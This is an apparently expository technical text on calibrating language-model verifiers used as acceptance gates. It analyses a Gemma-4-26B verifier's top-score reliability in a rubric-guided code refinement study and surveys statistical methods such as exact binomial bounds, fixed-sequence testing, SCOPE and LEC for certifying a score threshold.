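Gemma-4-26B, an open-weight model from Google DeepMind, was the smallest model in the study. Its verifier was poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.165. For GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, LeVine and colleagues report ECE values between 0.063 and 0.115 in different parts of the paper.

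Gemma's middle scores ranked drafts in the wrong order. In the 0.6 bin, 60% of drafts were correct, but in the 0.8 bin none were, although the prompt reserves scores of 8 and 9 for code that is nearly ready to run. The top bin, for scores of 10, held 329 of the 580 drafts, and 87% of those were correct, compared with 60% in the next most accurate bin. About 43 drafts in the top bin were wrong.

The same model then served as the verifier for best-of-five selection, with the same rubric and scoring prompts. The table compares the two uses.

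| Gemma-4-26B as verifier | Drafts from the refinement loop | Independent drafts for best-of-five |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts scored | 580 | 2,160 |
| ECE | 0.165 | 0.210 |
| AUROC | 0.795 | 0.700 |
| Top-bin accuracy | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Task success of the whole method | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Selection without the rubric reached about 0.53, and selection with it did slightly worse. Weighting the published results for each task family by the family's size gives about 0.50 for a single Gemma draft, so drawing five drafts and grading them against a rubric gained nothing over drawing one.

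### Splitting the calibration error

The top bin's share of Gemma's ECE is its share of the drafts times its gap:

$$\frac{329}{580}\times|0.87-1.00|\approx 0.074.$$

The 251 drafts that scored below 10 contribute the remaining 0.091, or 55% of the total. Their average gap is about 0.21. Their contribution doesn't affect the accuracy of the drafts the loop accepts at 10.

LeVine and colleagues don't report the sizes of the middle bins, but the 0.8 bin held at most about 66 drafts, because each has a gap of 0.8 and together they can't add more than 0.091 to the ECE. The bin might have held only three or four drafts. If so, the fact that none were correct, which is the most striking sign of disorder, would be weak evidence about how the verifier ranks.

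The AUROC of 0.795 is close to those of GPT-4.1-mini (0.796) and GPT-4.1 (0.764), even though the verifier's scores are disordered, probably because the top bin is large. LeVine and colleagues don't report what share of Gemma's lower-scoring drafts were correct, but if it were 30%, a verifier that could only distinguish a 10 from any lower score would have an AUROC of about 0.80. An AUROC measured on these drafts is therefore weak evidence of how well the scores below 10 are ordered.

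### Why ranking needs the middle of the scale

LeVine and colleagues state what selection needs as a condition on every pair of candidates *c<sub>i</sub>* and *c<sub>j</sub>* with scores *s<sub>i</sub>* and *s<sub>j</sub>*:

$$P(\text{correct}(c_i))>P(\text{correct}(c_j))\;\Longrightarrow\; s_i>s_j.$$

Gemma's scores don't meet this condition. If one draft scores 0.6 and another scores 0.8, selection runs the 0.8 draft, which is wrong, and discards the 0.6 draft, which had a 60% chance of being right. The loop would revise either draft.

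The condition is stricter than necessary for selection. When one of five candidates scores 10, that candidate is selected, and the order of the other four doesn't matter. Disorder in the middle bins can cause a bad choice only when no candidate scores 10.

RubricRefine also makes some use of the lower scores, although LeVine and colleagues write that no decision depends on them. Its rules for giving up and for running the best draft when none reaches 10 both compare scores below the maximum. These rules hardly mattered for Gemma, because about 97% of its runs ended by the second round, before either could apply.

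Revision also has an advantage over selection because it uses the itemised feedback. A note that the output is a string and should be a number helps the generator whether the draft scored 5 or 7, but selection reduces the feedback to one number. A simpler checker showed the same difference between revision and selection. LeVine and colleagues tested four OpenAI models with a program that checks only the format and syntax of the code and whether each tool call matches the documented signature. Using the program for feedback in the loop raised success from 0.64–0.67 to 0.70–0.73, while using it to choose among five candidates lowered success to 0.54–0.57.

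A gate doesn't depend on the order of the lower scores, but it matters how many correct drafts receive them. If 60% of the drafts in a lower bin are right, the loop sends those back for revision too, which may break them. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) treats this as a basic difference between repair and selection, since repeatedly rewriting one candidate can damage a valid one as well as fix an invalid one. LeVine and colleagues saw something similar in o3-mini's trade calculations, where success fell when they allowed more than two rounds.

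### The same verifier on independent drafts

LeVine and colleagues call their claim about top-bin reliability "correct but narrower than it sounds". With the same verifier and prompts, 87% of the refinement-loop drafts in Gemma's top bin were correct, compared with 77% of the independent drafts in that bin. They conclude that the reliability comes from the verifier and the loop together.

Ten percentage points can decide whether a gate is worth having. Suppose a wrong action costs four times what a right one gains, so that break-even accuracy is 0.8. In units of *g*, the gain from a right action, each accepted draft is worth

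0.87 − 4 × 0.13 = +0.35

if it comes from the loop, and

0.77 − 4 × 0.23 = −0.15

if it is an independent sample. An owner who measured the top bin on refined drafts and then put the gate on single drafts would lose on average every time it opened. The same reversal happens for any cost ratio between about 3.3 and 6.7.

The results behind the 0.77 average also vary widely by task. Independent drafts that Gemma scored 10 were always right for DNA sequences and right 82% of the time for trade calculations. For travel planning, LeVine and colleagues examined 135 sets of five drafts. Only 13 sets contained a draft that scored 10, and the selected draft was wrong in all 13.

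They attribute the failure of selection to disordered scores and a lack of correct candidates. A single Gemma draft solves only 2% or 3% of travel tasks, and ranking can't help when none of the candidates is correct.

A rough calculation separates the two. If each draft has a 3% chance of being right, five independent drafts include a correct one about 14% of the time. A perfect ranker that also solved all 33 of the other tasks would reach

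(33 + 0.14 × 15) / 48 ≈ 0.73,

which is still well short of the loop's 0.85. The shortage of correct travel programs therefore explains at least 0.12 of the 0.35 gap between selection and the loop. Mistakes by the verifier can explain at most the other 0.23. That remainder includes wrong 10s as well as disorder in the middle, and some sets from the other families must have lacked a correct draft too. Qwen3.6-27B fits the same account. It was the other model for which a rubric added nothing to selection, and its single drafts also solved only 3% of travel tasks.

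Much of the difference between 0.50 and 0.85 comes from whether there were correct programs to accept, so ranking with a disordered score doesn't explain all of it.

The shortage of correct programs also helps explain why the top bin was unreliable. The 135 travel sets held 675 drafts, nearly all wrong, so a verifier that gave a 10 to one wrong draft in fifty would have produced about 13 false 10s. The refinement loop solved 83% of the same tasks, so its verifier scored many more correct programs, and a program that received a 10 was much more likely to be correct.

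Revising against a verifier's feedback could also have made its top score less trustworthy. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) warns that a verifier that is reliable on isolated cases can accumulate false acceptances when a generator keeps adapting to it. Gemma's loop averaged 1.73 rounds, which left little opportunity for this. A loop that ran for fifty rounds might have a less accurate top bin.

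### When the specification is wrong

The verifier checks a draft against a rubric that comes from the documentation. LeVine and colleagues tested the effect of bad documentation, with GPT-4o as both generator and verifier. They changed only the text that the model saw and left the tools unchanged, so every task remained solvable.

One test cut the last quarter, half or three quarters of each tool's description. Success with single drafts fell from 0.713 to between 0.352 and 0.377. RubricRefine also fell sharply but kept its lead. The other test replaced every parameter name with a meaningless one such as arg0 or arg1. Single drafts fell only to 0.600, but RubricRefine fell from 0.831 to 0.421, which took it from 0.118 ahead of single drafts to 0.179 behind.

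The prompts suggest why. For tools with a fixed list of arguments, the rubric must require the program to pass each argument by its documented name, and a draft that passes them by position can't count as fully correct. If the documentation gives false names, a call by position would normally still work in Python, but a call that uses those names, as the rubric requires, would fail. The loop therefore tends to turn working code into broken code and then give it a high score. That score accurately measures how well the code matches the false documentation.

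LeVine and colleagues don't report the top bin's accuracy in this test, or how many runs reached 10. If nine in ten runs still reached 10, as they do under normal conditions, the top bin's accuracy was at most 0.47.

A rubric can also be wrong when the documentation is right. On API-Bank, a benchmark made up mostly of single tool calls taken from longer dialogues, RubricRefine scored 0.68 to 0.70, while single drafts scored 0.72. LeVine and colleagues found 62 cases in which the single draft was right and RubricRefine was wrong. In 69% of them, the rubric had directed the generator to the wrong tool. In 17 cases, the correct call cancelled a registration, but the verifier rejected it and the loop revised it towards a call that modified the registration.

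The 0.87 also warrants caution because the published prompts include examples that use M3ToolEval's own tools, such as a call to the message decoder with a shift of 2. Rubrics for unfamiliar tools may be worse, and a score of 10 may then be less reliable. RubricRefine also beat the baseline on AppWorld, a benchmark of longer tasks with many apps, but the calibration measurements cover only M3ToolEval.

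### How much the gate adds to repair

A success rate of 0.85 for the whole loop doesn't show how much the stopping rule contributed. Measuring its contribution would require comparing the loop with one that makes the same repairs but ignores the score, for example by always revising once and then running the result. LeVine and colleagues report no such comparison.

The figures suggest that most of the gain comes from one repair. For the four OpenAI models, allowing a second round raised success by an average of 0.17, out of a full gain of about 0.2 over a single draft, and later rounds added almost nothing. The content of the feedback mattered too. Self-Refine, an older method in which a model criticises its own draft in free text, scored 0.60 with GPT-4.1 under the same five-round limit, below the single-draft baseline.

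The loop stopped at the second round in 99% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 97% of runs with Qwen3.6-27B. No Sonnet runs stopped at the first round. For both models, always revising once without looking at any score would have run the same program almost every time.

Gemma's gate did more, with about 31% of its runs stopping at the first draft, 66% at the second and 4% at the third. Always revising once would have given the same program in about two thirds of runs. In most of the others, it would have revised a draft that had already scored 10, and it is unknown whether that would have helped or harmed.

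The gate saved computation compared with a loop that always used all five rounds. Writing the rubric takes one model call, and each round takes two more, one to write the draft and one to grade it. Five full rounds would need 11 calls, and Gemma's runs averaged 4.47. But always revising once would need only four, since the last draft doesn't need a grade. Unlike that rule, the gate can use more rounds on hard tasks and fewer on easy ones, and it also shows which final programs are less trustworthy.

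That second advantage was small here, because about 97% of tasks ended with a draft that scored 10. Only 329 of the 580 scored drafts (57%) were in the top bin, but many of the rest were early drafts of programs that reached 10 one round later. Running every final draft gave a success rate of 0.85, and running only those that scored 10 would have given about 0.87. RubricRefine never withheld a program, so the experiment tests the maximum score as a reason to stop revising and gives only indirect evidence about using it to decide whether to run a program at all.

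Studies of other loops separate some of these effects. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites a controlled study of code repair that distinguishes the value of feedback from the effects of resampling, corrected formatting and extra computation. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) compared a planner that received a verifier's feedback with one that started over, under the same limits. On randomly generated grids, feedback raised "verified coverage", the paper's measure of success, by about 14 percentage points. On another group of problems, restarting without feedback achieved most of the full method's improvement over a single attempt.

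Passing the gate more often doesn't prove that a loop works, because the loop is designed to produce passes. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) examines this problem in clinical notes from 250 encounters. Refinement raised the share of a small language model's notes that passed the gate from 26.8% to 83.2% and cut critical hallucinations from 26 to 6. But word overlap with the reference notes, a measure outside the loop, fell from 0.536 to 0.502, because the gate's rubric rewarded lists of detail that the reference notes didn't contain. LeVine and colleagues avoid this problem by executing every program and comparing its output with a stored answer.

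A loop can also fail because its verifier doesn't detect the errors. In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026), a model drew a box around the object that a phrase described, revised the box several times, and judged at each step whether it was right. Every policy that used the model's confidence to choose a box did worse than keeping the first one. In one picture, the model was supposed to find a motorcycle parked in front of a truck. It boxed the wrong motorcycle at every step with a confidence of about 0.95, so a gate at high confidence would have accepted the first box.

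## Statistics: how many cases it takes to trust a small top bin

Gemma's top-bin accuracy of 87% is the share of correct drafts in one sample. Anyone using the score as a gate needs to know the share among future outputs, which could be lower. Top bins are often small, and a smaller sample is consistent with a wider range of true accuracies.

### Exact bounds and the rule of three

Suppose an owner picks *n* outputs at random from the top bin, checks them all and finds *k* wrong. The exact upper bound on the bin's true error rate, at confidence 1 − δ, is the value of *b* that solves

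$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta.$$

If the true error rate were above *b*, a result this good would have probability below δ. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) note in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that no tighter bound is possible in this setting, and that textbook inequalities such as Hoeffding's give somewhat looser bounds.

With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − *b*)<sup>*n*</sup> = δ, so the bin's accuracy is at least δ<sup>1/*n*</sup>. At one-sided 95% confidence, 30 correct outputs out of 30 show only that accuracy is at least 90.5%. The rule of three approximates the upper bound on the error rate as 3/*n* after *n* cases without an error, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

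| Accuracy to show | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

In the hotel example, where break-even accuracy is 0.9, 29 error-free cases are enough to trust the top bin. If costs rise until break-even accuracy is 0.99, the owner needs 299. Verifier A, with 4 errors among 200 top-scoring outputs, has a top-bin accuracy of at least 95.5%. Verifier B's top bin held only 20 outputs, so even with no errors, the lower bound on its accuracy would have been only 86%.

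These are minimum sample sizes, and a good gate can easily fail the test. A gate with a true accuracy of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error, and one with 99.9% has a 74% chance. An owner who expects a few errors should plan a larger sample from the start.

Extending the sample after a disappointing result weakens the test. Suppose an owner plans to accept a gate if it makes no errors in 299 cases, but after finding one error extends the sample to 473 and accepts the gate if there are no more. A gate that is exactly 99% accurate passes this two-stage test about 7.6% of the time, rather than 5%.

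### Sampling by score

If the top bin holds 2% of outputs, finding 299 top-bin cases in a random sample of all outputs takes about 15,000 labels, and 98% of those labels go to outputs the gate would not accept. A benchmark with 1,000 labelled answers would contain about 20 top-bin cases, as few as verifier B has.

The owner can avoid nearly all of this work by scoring the outputs first, which needs no labels, and then labelling a random sample from the top bin only. This doesn't bias the estimate, because top-bin accuracy is defined only over outputs with the top score. Geifman and El-Yaniv's proof uses the same fact. The accepted cases in a random sample behave like random draws from everything the gate would accept, so the bound depends on how many cases were accepted, not how many were rejected.

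The verifier must still score about 15,000 outputs, but that usually costs far less than having people check them. The scores also give the coverage to within about 0.2 percentage points. Labels from the top bin alone aren't enough to tell whether the next bin down would be safe to accept, or to calculate ECE or AUROC. The sample from the bin must also be random, because checking only the outputs that users complained about, or the ones that are easiest to check, would bias the estimate.

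### Repeated tasks

The binomial formula assumes independent cases, but LeVine and colleagues pooled Gemma's drafts over ten trials of a 48-task benchmark, so the 329 drafts in the top bin include an average of about seven per task. The trials differ because the generator samples with some randomness, but the verifier is nearly deterministic. If it misreads a task in one trial, it will probably misread it in others.

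If the 329 drafts were independent, the two-sided 95% interval around 87% would run from about 83% to 90%. If all attempts at a task succeeded or failed together, there would effectively be only 48 cases, and the interval would run from about 77% to 96%. (That is the usual normal approximation. The exact interval for 42 correct out of 48 is about 75% to 95%.)

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Survey statisticians use the formula

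$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where *m* is the number of cases per task and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts at the same task. With ρ = 0.5, the 329 drafts are worth about 84 independent cases, and the interval is about 80% to 94%.

This can change the decision. For a gate with a break-even accuracy of 0.8, the interval for independent cases is entirely above that threshold, but the interval for 48 tasks isn't. The same caution applies to LeVine and colleagues' figure for the whole method with Gemma, a success rate of 0.85 with a standard error of 0.01. That standard error measures how much the result varies when the same tasks are rerun. For new tasks of the same kind, the standard error could be as high as 0.05.

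Repeated attempts are still informative if the gate will only handle those 48 tasks. Otherwise, labelling one output from each of 300 tasks is much better than labelling 300 outputs from 48 tasks. An owner who has only repeated attempts should calculate the interval by resampling whole tasks, so that attempts at the same task stay together.

### Choosing a prompt or threshold after seeing the results

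Suppose an owner tries 20 grading prompts, each on its own 30 top-bin outputs, and keeps the one with the best result. If every prompt's top bin is truly 90% accurate, each has a probability of 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4.2%, of a perfect score. The chance that at least one of them gets 30 out of 30 is

$$1-(1-0.042)^{20}\approx 0.58.$$

The owner would then report a perfect record for a gate that is wrong one time in ten. Even if every prompt were only 85% accurate, the chance of at least one perfect score would be 14%.

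*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) shows that if *N* options are all bad and each independently passes its test with probability δ, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − (1 − δ)<sup>*N*</sup>. With 20 options and δ = 0.05, that chance is 64%.

The simplest remedy is to choose the winner on one set of outputs and test it on a fresh set, which requires no correction. If there are too few labels for that, the owner can apply a Bonferroni correction, dividing δ by the number of options. With 20 options, showing 90% accuracy then takes 57 error-free cases instead of 29, and showing 99% takes 597 instead of 299.

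People usually test all the options on the same outputs, so the results are correlated and a false pass is less likely than these formulas suggest. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) points out that the Bonferroni correction is then stricter than necessary, especially for neighbouring thresholds, which accept almost the same cases.

A gate fixed at the maximum score before anyone looks at the labels needs no correction for choosing a threshold. But if the owner tried 20 prompts before settling on one, the correction for 20 options still applies.

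### Selection with guaranteed risk

Several procedures search for a threshold and still control the error rate of the gate they produce. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, selection with guaranteed risk, takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, a target error rate and *m* labelled cases. It works as follows:

1. Sort the labelled cases by confidence.
2. Use the confidence of the middle case as a trial threshold, and count the errors among the cases at or above it.
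3. Calculate the exact binomial bound for those cases, with δ divided by the number of rounds, which is log<sub>2</sub> *m* rounded up.
4. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise try a higher one. Halve the remaining range each time until the rounds run out.

The method returns the last threshold along with its bound. With 5,000 labelled cases there are 13 rounds, so each round uses δ/13.

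Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on image classifiers with δ = 0.001. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the classifier could answer 79% of the test cases at a target error rate of 1%, and 0.9% of those answers were wrong. On ImageNet, where an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the top five guesses, it could answer 59% at a 2% target. On the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it could answer only 21% at the same target.

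The guarantee requires the labelled and future cases to be independent draws from the same source, but it holds even if the confidence score is poor. A badly skewed score may leave the bound far from the target, so the owner should check the bound the method returns.

The proof has a small gap because it treats each trial threshold as if it were fixed in advance. After the first round, the search picks thresholds using the labels, so a strict version would have to divide δ among all the thresholds the search could reach.

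### Fixed-sequence testing

Fixed-sequence testing closes that gap by setting the order of the thresholds before looking at the labels. Jung and colleagues use it for language-model judges. They start at a very high confidence threshold, such as 0.999, and calculate the exact upper bound on how often the judge disagrees with humans in cases at or above it. If the bound is within the target, they move to the next lower threshold. They stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

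Every test uses the full δ, even though there may be hundreds of tests. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the probability of accepting any threshold whose true error rate is too high is still at most δ. To accept any such threshold, the procedure must first accept the earliest one in the sequence, and the probability of that is at most δ. Later mistakes don't add to the risk because they can happen only after that first one.

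Jung and colleagues tested the method with 500 labelled cases and δ = 0.1, and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. They used a cascade of judges that starts with a cheap model and passes uncertain cases to stronger ones. Each judge gets an equal share of δ, and its threshold comes only from the labelled cases that earlier judges passed to it.

For summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with the human majority, the cascade met the target in 90.8% of runs and judged 55.7% of cases. GPT-4 alone, using the lowest threshold whose observed agreement met the target, succeeded in only 47.5% of runs and judged a similar share of cases, 57.7%. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, where the target was 85%, the cascade succeeded in 91.0% of runs and GPT-4 alone in 54.4%.

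A success rate near one half is expected without a safety margin, because the lowest threshold that just meets the target on the labelled cases is about as likely to miss it on new ones as to meet it. Treating GPT-4's confidence as accurate was even worse on Chatbot Arena, where it met the target in 0.1% of runs.

Jung and colleagues' guarantee also requires the labelled and future cases to come from the same source. It covers agreement with people, who may be wrong. For a gate fixed at the maximum score, the sequence has only one step, so the procedure reduces to a single exact test.

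If the top bin is small, a longer sequence of thresholds can fail at the first one. With a 10% error target and δ = 0.1, a threshold needs at least 22 error-free cases to pass. If only ten of the 500 labelled cases reach 0.999, the upper bound on the error rate there is 21% even when all ten are right. Applied literally, the rule then stops and accepts nothing, however good the next bins are. The owner can avoid this by deciding in advance to start at a lower threshold, or by using a version described by Angelopoulos and colleagues in which several starting points share δ.

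### When agreement doesn't rise with confidence

Jung and colleagues chose this order because they expected disagreement with humans to grow steadily as the threshold falls. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that it doesn't always. With GPT-4 as the judge, agreement with humans sometimes fell as confidence rose. This happened both with the probability the model assigned to its own answer and with Jung and colleagues' preferred measure, which shows the model examples of several annotators' choices and averages its answers. With Llama3-8B on Chatbot Arena, raising the threshold on that measure didn't steadily raise agreement among the accepted cases.

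The guarantee of Jung and colleagues' fixed-sequence procedure doesn't require accuracy to rise steadily with the score, so Jin and colleagues go too far in concluding that it is weaker when accuracy doesn't. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that any testing order controls the error rate if it is fixed before anyone sees the labels. A poor order reduces coverage instead. If the top bin is 88% accurate and the much larger bin below it is 97% accurate, a procedure with a 90% target will usually stop at the top bin and accept nothing. Selection with guaranteed risk can lose coverage in a similar way, because its search discards half of the remaining range after each test.

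When accuracy does not rise consistently with score, a stricter gate can also be less safe. Suppose a low threshold passes a test because most of the accepted cases come from the 97% bin. If the owner then raises the threshold to the maximum to be careful, the gate accepts only the 88% bin. Fixed-sequence testing prevents this because a threshold can pass only if every stricter threshold in the sequence has passed.

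Jin and colleagues' own experiments did show low success rates. They used 500 labelled cases, δ = 0.1 and a target of 85% agreement. In a cascade that began with the small model Mistral-7B, Jung and colleagues' confidence measure met the target in between 37% and 74% of runs, depending on the dataset. Jin and colleagues trained a new confidence measure to order cases better, but it raised success only to between 43% and 82%. Disorder alone shouldn't push a correctly run fixed-sequence test below 90%, apart from chance variation in the test sets, so something else probably contributed, such as how the experiment counted runs that accepted few or no cases.

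### SCOPE and LEC

Two methods accept more outputs by offering a weaker guarantee. *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2026) applies its rule to question answering, and *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) adapts the same rule to judges that compare two responses. SCOPE first runs the judge on each pair in both orders and averages the two probabilities, which reduces any bias toward the response shown first. The judgment is less certain when the average is closer to one half.

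Both methods then keep the same kind of running total as *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, where errors raise the total and correct answers lower it. They pick the loosest threshold at which the total is −1 or less. For *n* accepted cases and a target error rate α, the number of errors can't exceed α*n* − 1. With no errors, a threshold needs at least 1/α accepted cases to pass, compared with about 3/α under the rule of three. For a 1% target, that is 100 cases instead of 299.

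Badshah and colleagues tested SCOPE on 1,000 random splits, each with 1,000 labelled cases and 1,000 test cases. With a target error rate of 10%, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% on all three benchmarks. On RewardBench, SCOPE accepted 89% of judgments from a 14-billion-parameter model and 98% from a 32-billion-parameter model. The larger model was already right on 89.4% of cases, so SCOPE had to reject very few to meet the target. Wang and colleagues report that LEC accepted 9% more correct answers on TriviaQA than methods that use confidence bounds.

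The guarantee covers only the average error over all the calibration sets an owner might have drawn. Even if that average is 9.8%, the error can exceed 10% on many individual splits. An owner usually draws one calibration set and deploys one gate, so a bound that holds for at least 95% of calibration sets is more useful.

The average error among accepted outputs can exceed α even when the labelled and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, although both papers state that it can't. Suppose 12% of a verifier's outputs are wrong at every score, and the target α is 10%. There is about a 28% chance that the ten highest-scoring labelled cases are all correct, and the rule then accepts a threshold. Whichever threshold it picks, 12% of the accepted future outputs will be wrong. Calibration sets for which the rule accepts no threshold don't lower this figure,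 because they contribute no accepted outputs.

The experiments suggest that the rule works well with informative scores and 1,000 labelled cases. It gives much less protection when the top bin is small and its accuracy is just below the target.

The table gives the smallest error-free bin that each procedure would accept at a 10% target, with δ = 0.05 for procedures that have a δ.

| Procedure | Error-free cases needed | What the procedure promises |
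|---|---|---|
| Exact test of one gate fixed in advance | 29 | A gate that misses the target passes with at most 5% probability |
| Bonferroni correction for 20 options | 57 | The same, whichever passing option the owner picks |
| Selection with guaranteed risk, 500 labelled cases (Geifman and El-Yaniv) | 50 | The returned bound is too low with at most 5% probability |
| Fixed-sequence testing (Jung and colleagues) | 29 at each threshold | At most 5% probability that any accepted threshold misses the target |
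| LEC and SCOPE (Wang and colleagues; Badshah and colleagues) | 10 | Average error at or below the target, with the exception described above |

All of these promises lapse if the gate starts to receive a different kind of output.

### Auto-labelling: weak models, expensive checks

Companies that build datasets use the same kind of gate to reduce human labelling. A model labels the cases it is most confident about, and people label some of the rest. Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues (2022) studied such a system in *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling*. In each round, the system trains a model on the human labels collected so far and uses separate human-labelled validation cases to find a confidence threshold that meets the error target. It accepts the model's labels above the threshold and removes those cases from the pool. People then label a few of the remaining cases for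 the next round.

The clearest example uses points on two concentric circles, one for each class. The model can only draw a straight line, so it gets about half the points wrong however well it is trained. But far out on one side of a suitable line, nearly all the points belong to the outer circle. The system labels those, removes them and draws another line. With a 1% error target, it labelled almost all the points with less than 1% error. Training one good model first and then applying a threshold labelled only about 25%. A model with poor overall accuracy can therefore label a large share of the data accurately if it is confident in the right region.

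The difficulty is getting enough labeled validation cases. Vishwakarma and colleagues set a 10% error target on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of pictures in 200 classes, and varied the number of validation cases.

| Validation labels | Share labelled, no safety margin | Error | Share labelled, with safety margin | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| 6,000 | 17% | 14.2% | 10% | 10.6% |
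| 10,000 | 44% | 13.4% | 32% | 9.0% |

With 2,000 validation labels, the system labelled nothing. With 10,000, it labelled 32% of the pool and met the error target when it added a safety margin to the estimated error. Without the margin, it labelled more of the pool but missed the target.

The number of classes explains much of this result. The system sets a separate threshold for each class, so 2,000 validation labels amount to about ten per class, too few to show 90% accuracy even if none is wrong. It also discards any threshold with too few validation cases above it. On film reviews, with two classes and a 5% error target, 200 validation labels were enough for the system to label 68% of the pool with 2.3% error.

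Vishwakarma and colleagues also prove a general guarantee, which needs on the order of 1/ε² validation labels in each round to keep the excess error near ε. For ε = 0.01, that is about 10,000 labels, ignoring constant factors. This is far more than the 299 error-free cases used to test one gate that the owner has already fixed, because the guarantee must cover every model and threshold the system might choose.

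The system draws its validation cases at random from the whole pool, so many of them score below any threshold it could use. Vishwakarma and colleagues suggest that active testing, which labels the cases most informative about the error rate, might reduce the number needed. For a gate fixed at the maximum score, labelling only top-scoring outputs already achieves most of that reduction.

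## Experiments on language-model judges: what the top bin contains

In the tool-use experiment, the drafts that Gemma-4-26B gave its highest score were much more accurate than the rest. In published experiments on other language-model verifiers, the highest score is often much less informative. Some models give it to nearly everything, so a gate at that score rejects very little.

A top-bin accuracy therefore has to be compared with the accuracy of all the outputs. If 87% of all outputs are correct, a verifier that assigns 10s at random will also have 87% top-bin accuracy. A large top bin also limits how accurate it can be. If overall accuracy is *a* and the top bin contains a fraction κ of the outputs, top-bin accuracy can't exceed *a*/κ, because the top bin can't contain more correct outputs than there are in total. For example, if 75% of outputs are correct and 90% get the top score, the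 top bin is at most 83% accurate.

### Saturated scores

In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to check solutions to mathematics and programming problems. The model reads a problem and two candidate solutions, then rates each solution from 0 to 10, where 10 means high confidence that it is correct. Stored answers provided the ground truth for mathematics, and test cases provided it for code. The mathematics data contained 3,634 pairs of solutions to 628 questions, with 294 pairs held out for validation.

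Before training, the model gave mostly 10s, and about half of the solutions were correct at every rating. A gate at 10 would have let nearly everything through. The 50% accuracy reflected the share of solutions that were correct, not the model's ability to grade them. On easier problems, with 95% of solutions correct, a model equally unable to tell right from wrong would have a 95% accurate top bin and look like an excellent gate.

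Training replaced this habit with a reward that makes careless 10s expensive. A rating *v* first becomes a probability squeezed between 0.1 and 0.9,

$$\hat p = 0.1+0.08\,v,$$

and the reward is log *p̂* if the solution is correct and log(1 − *p̂*) if it is wrong. A 10 on a correct solution costs 0.11, a 10 on a wrong one costs 2.30, and a 5 costs 0.69 either way. When half of the solutions are wrong, a model that always answers 10 loses 1.20 per solution on average, so even answering 5 every time would be better.

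The model's ratings drifted towards 5 when training moved on to code and harder problems. If they had settled there, a gate that accepted only 10s would have accepted nothing. Garg and colleagues gave the model more room to reason, rewarded variety in its outputs and removed the hardest problems. The final verifier spread its ratings over the scale, and accuracy rose with the rating, staying close to the diagonal of the reliability diagram.

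The best rating for a solution with probability *q* of being correct is the one that makes *p̂* equal to *q*. Because of the squeeze, that rating is 10 for every *q* of 0.9 or more, so the model gains no reward by saving its 10s for solutions that are 99% likely to be correct. This verifier might be accurate enough for someone with a break-even accuracy of 0.8, but someone who needs 0.99 would have to measure the top bin's accuracy and might find it too low.

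Garg and colleagues don't report how many 10s the verifier gave after training or how accurate those 10s were. They do show that the verifier is useful for deciding when to stop drawing solutions. Their system scores two solutions and draws more only if the verifier judges both wrong. With solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, this method reached an accuracy of 0.77 and used three quarters as many tokens as majority voting.

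### The confidence floor

Student grading shows a milder form of the same problem. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, decide whether student answers met a rubric item. The ground truth was the correct-or-incorrect labels supplied with three datasets: RiceChem (8,392 long chemistry answers), SciEntsBank (10,804 short science answers) and Beetle (3,559 short answers about electronics and circuits).

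The researchers measured the grader's confidence by asking it to rate itself from 1 to 10, by reading off the probability of the word "yes" or "no" in its verdict, or by running it five times and counting how many verdicts agreed. Averaged over models of similar size, the verdicts were right between 69% and 78% of the time, depending on the dataset and method.

Confidence was much higher than that. Of the self-ratings and word probabilities combined, 86% were above 0.8 and fewer than 1% were below 0.2. All five repeated verdicts agreed in 89.5% of cases. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues call this a "confidence floor", a level that scores hardly ever fall below, so a threshold set under it has almost no effect. A teacher who reviewed only grades with confidence below 0.5 would see almost none, though about a quarter of the grades were wrong.

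Thresholds therefore have to fit the scores a model actually gives. The study rescales the self-rating so that 10 becomes 1.00, 9 becomes 0.89 and 8 becomes 0.78, so a cut at 0.8 looks lenient but accepts only 9s and 10s. Setting the cut by rank, for example at the most confident fifth of grades, determines the coverage, but the accuracy still has to be measured on labelled cases.

The study gives no accuracy for the top bin, but the agreement scores allow an estimate. When nearly all outputs fall into two groups, AUROC determines how far the accuracy *p* of the upper group rises above the overall accuracy:

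$$p-a\approx\frac{a(1-a)(2\,\mathrm{AUROC}-1)}{\kappa}.$$

Across the seven models and three datasets, average accuracy was about 0.74 and average AUROC about 0.56. Coverage was 0.895, so unanimous verdicts were only about 0.025 more accurate than verdicts overall, roughly 76% compared with 74%. Grading five times therefore improved accuracy very little. No agreement threshold could have achieved a 10% error rate with useful coverage for any of the models.

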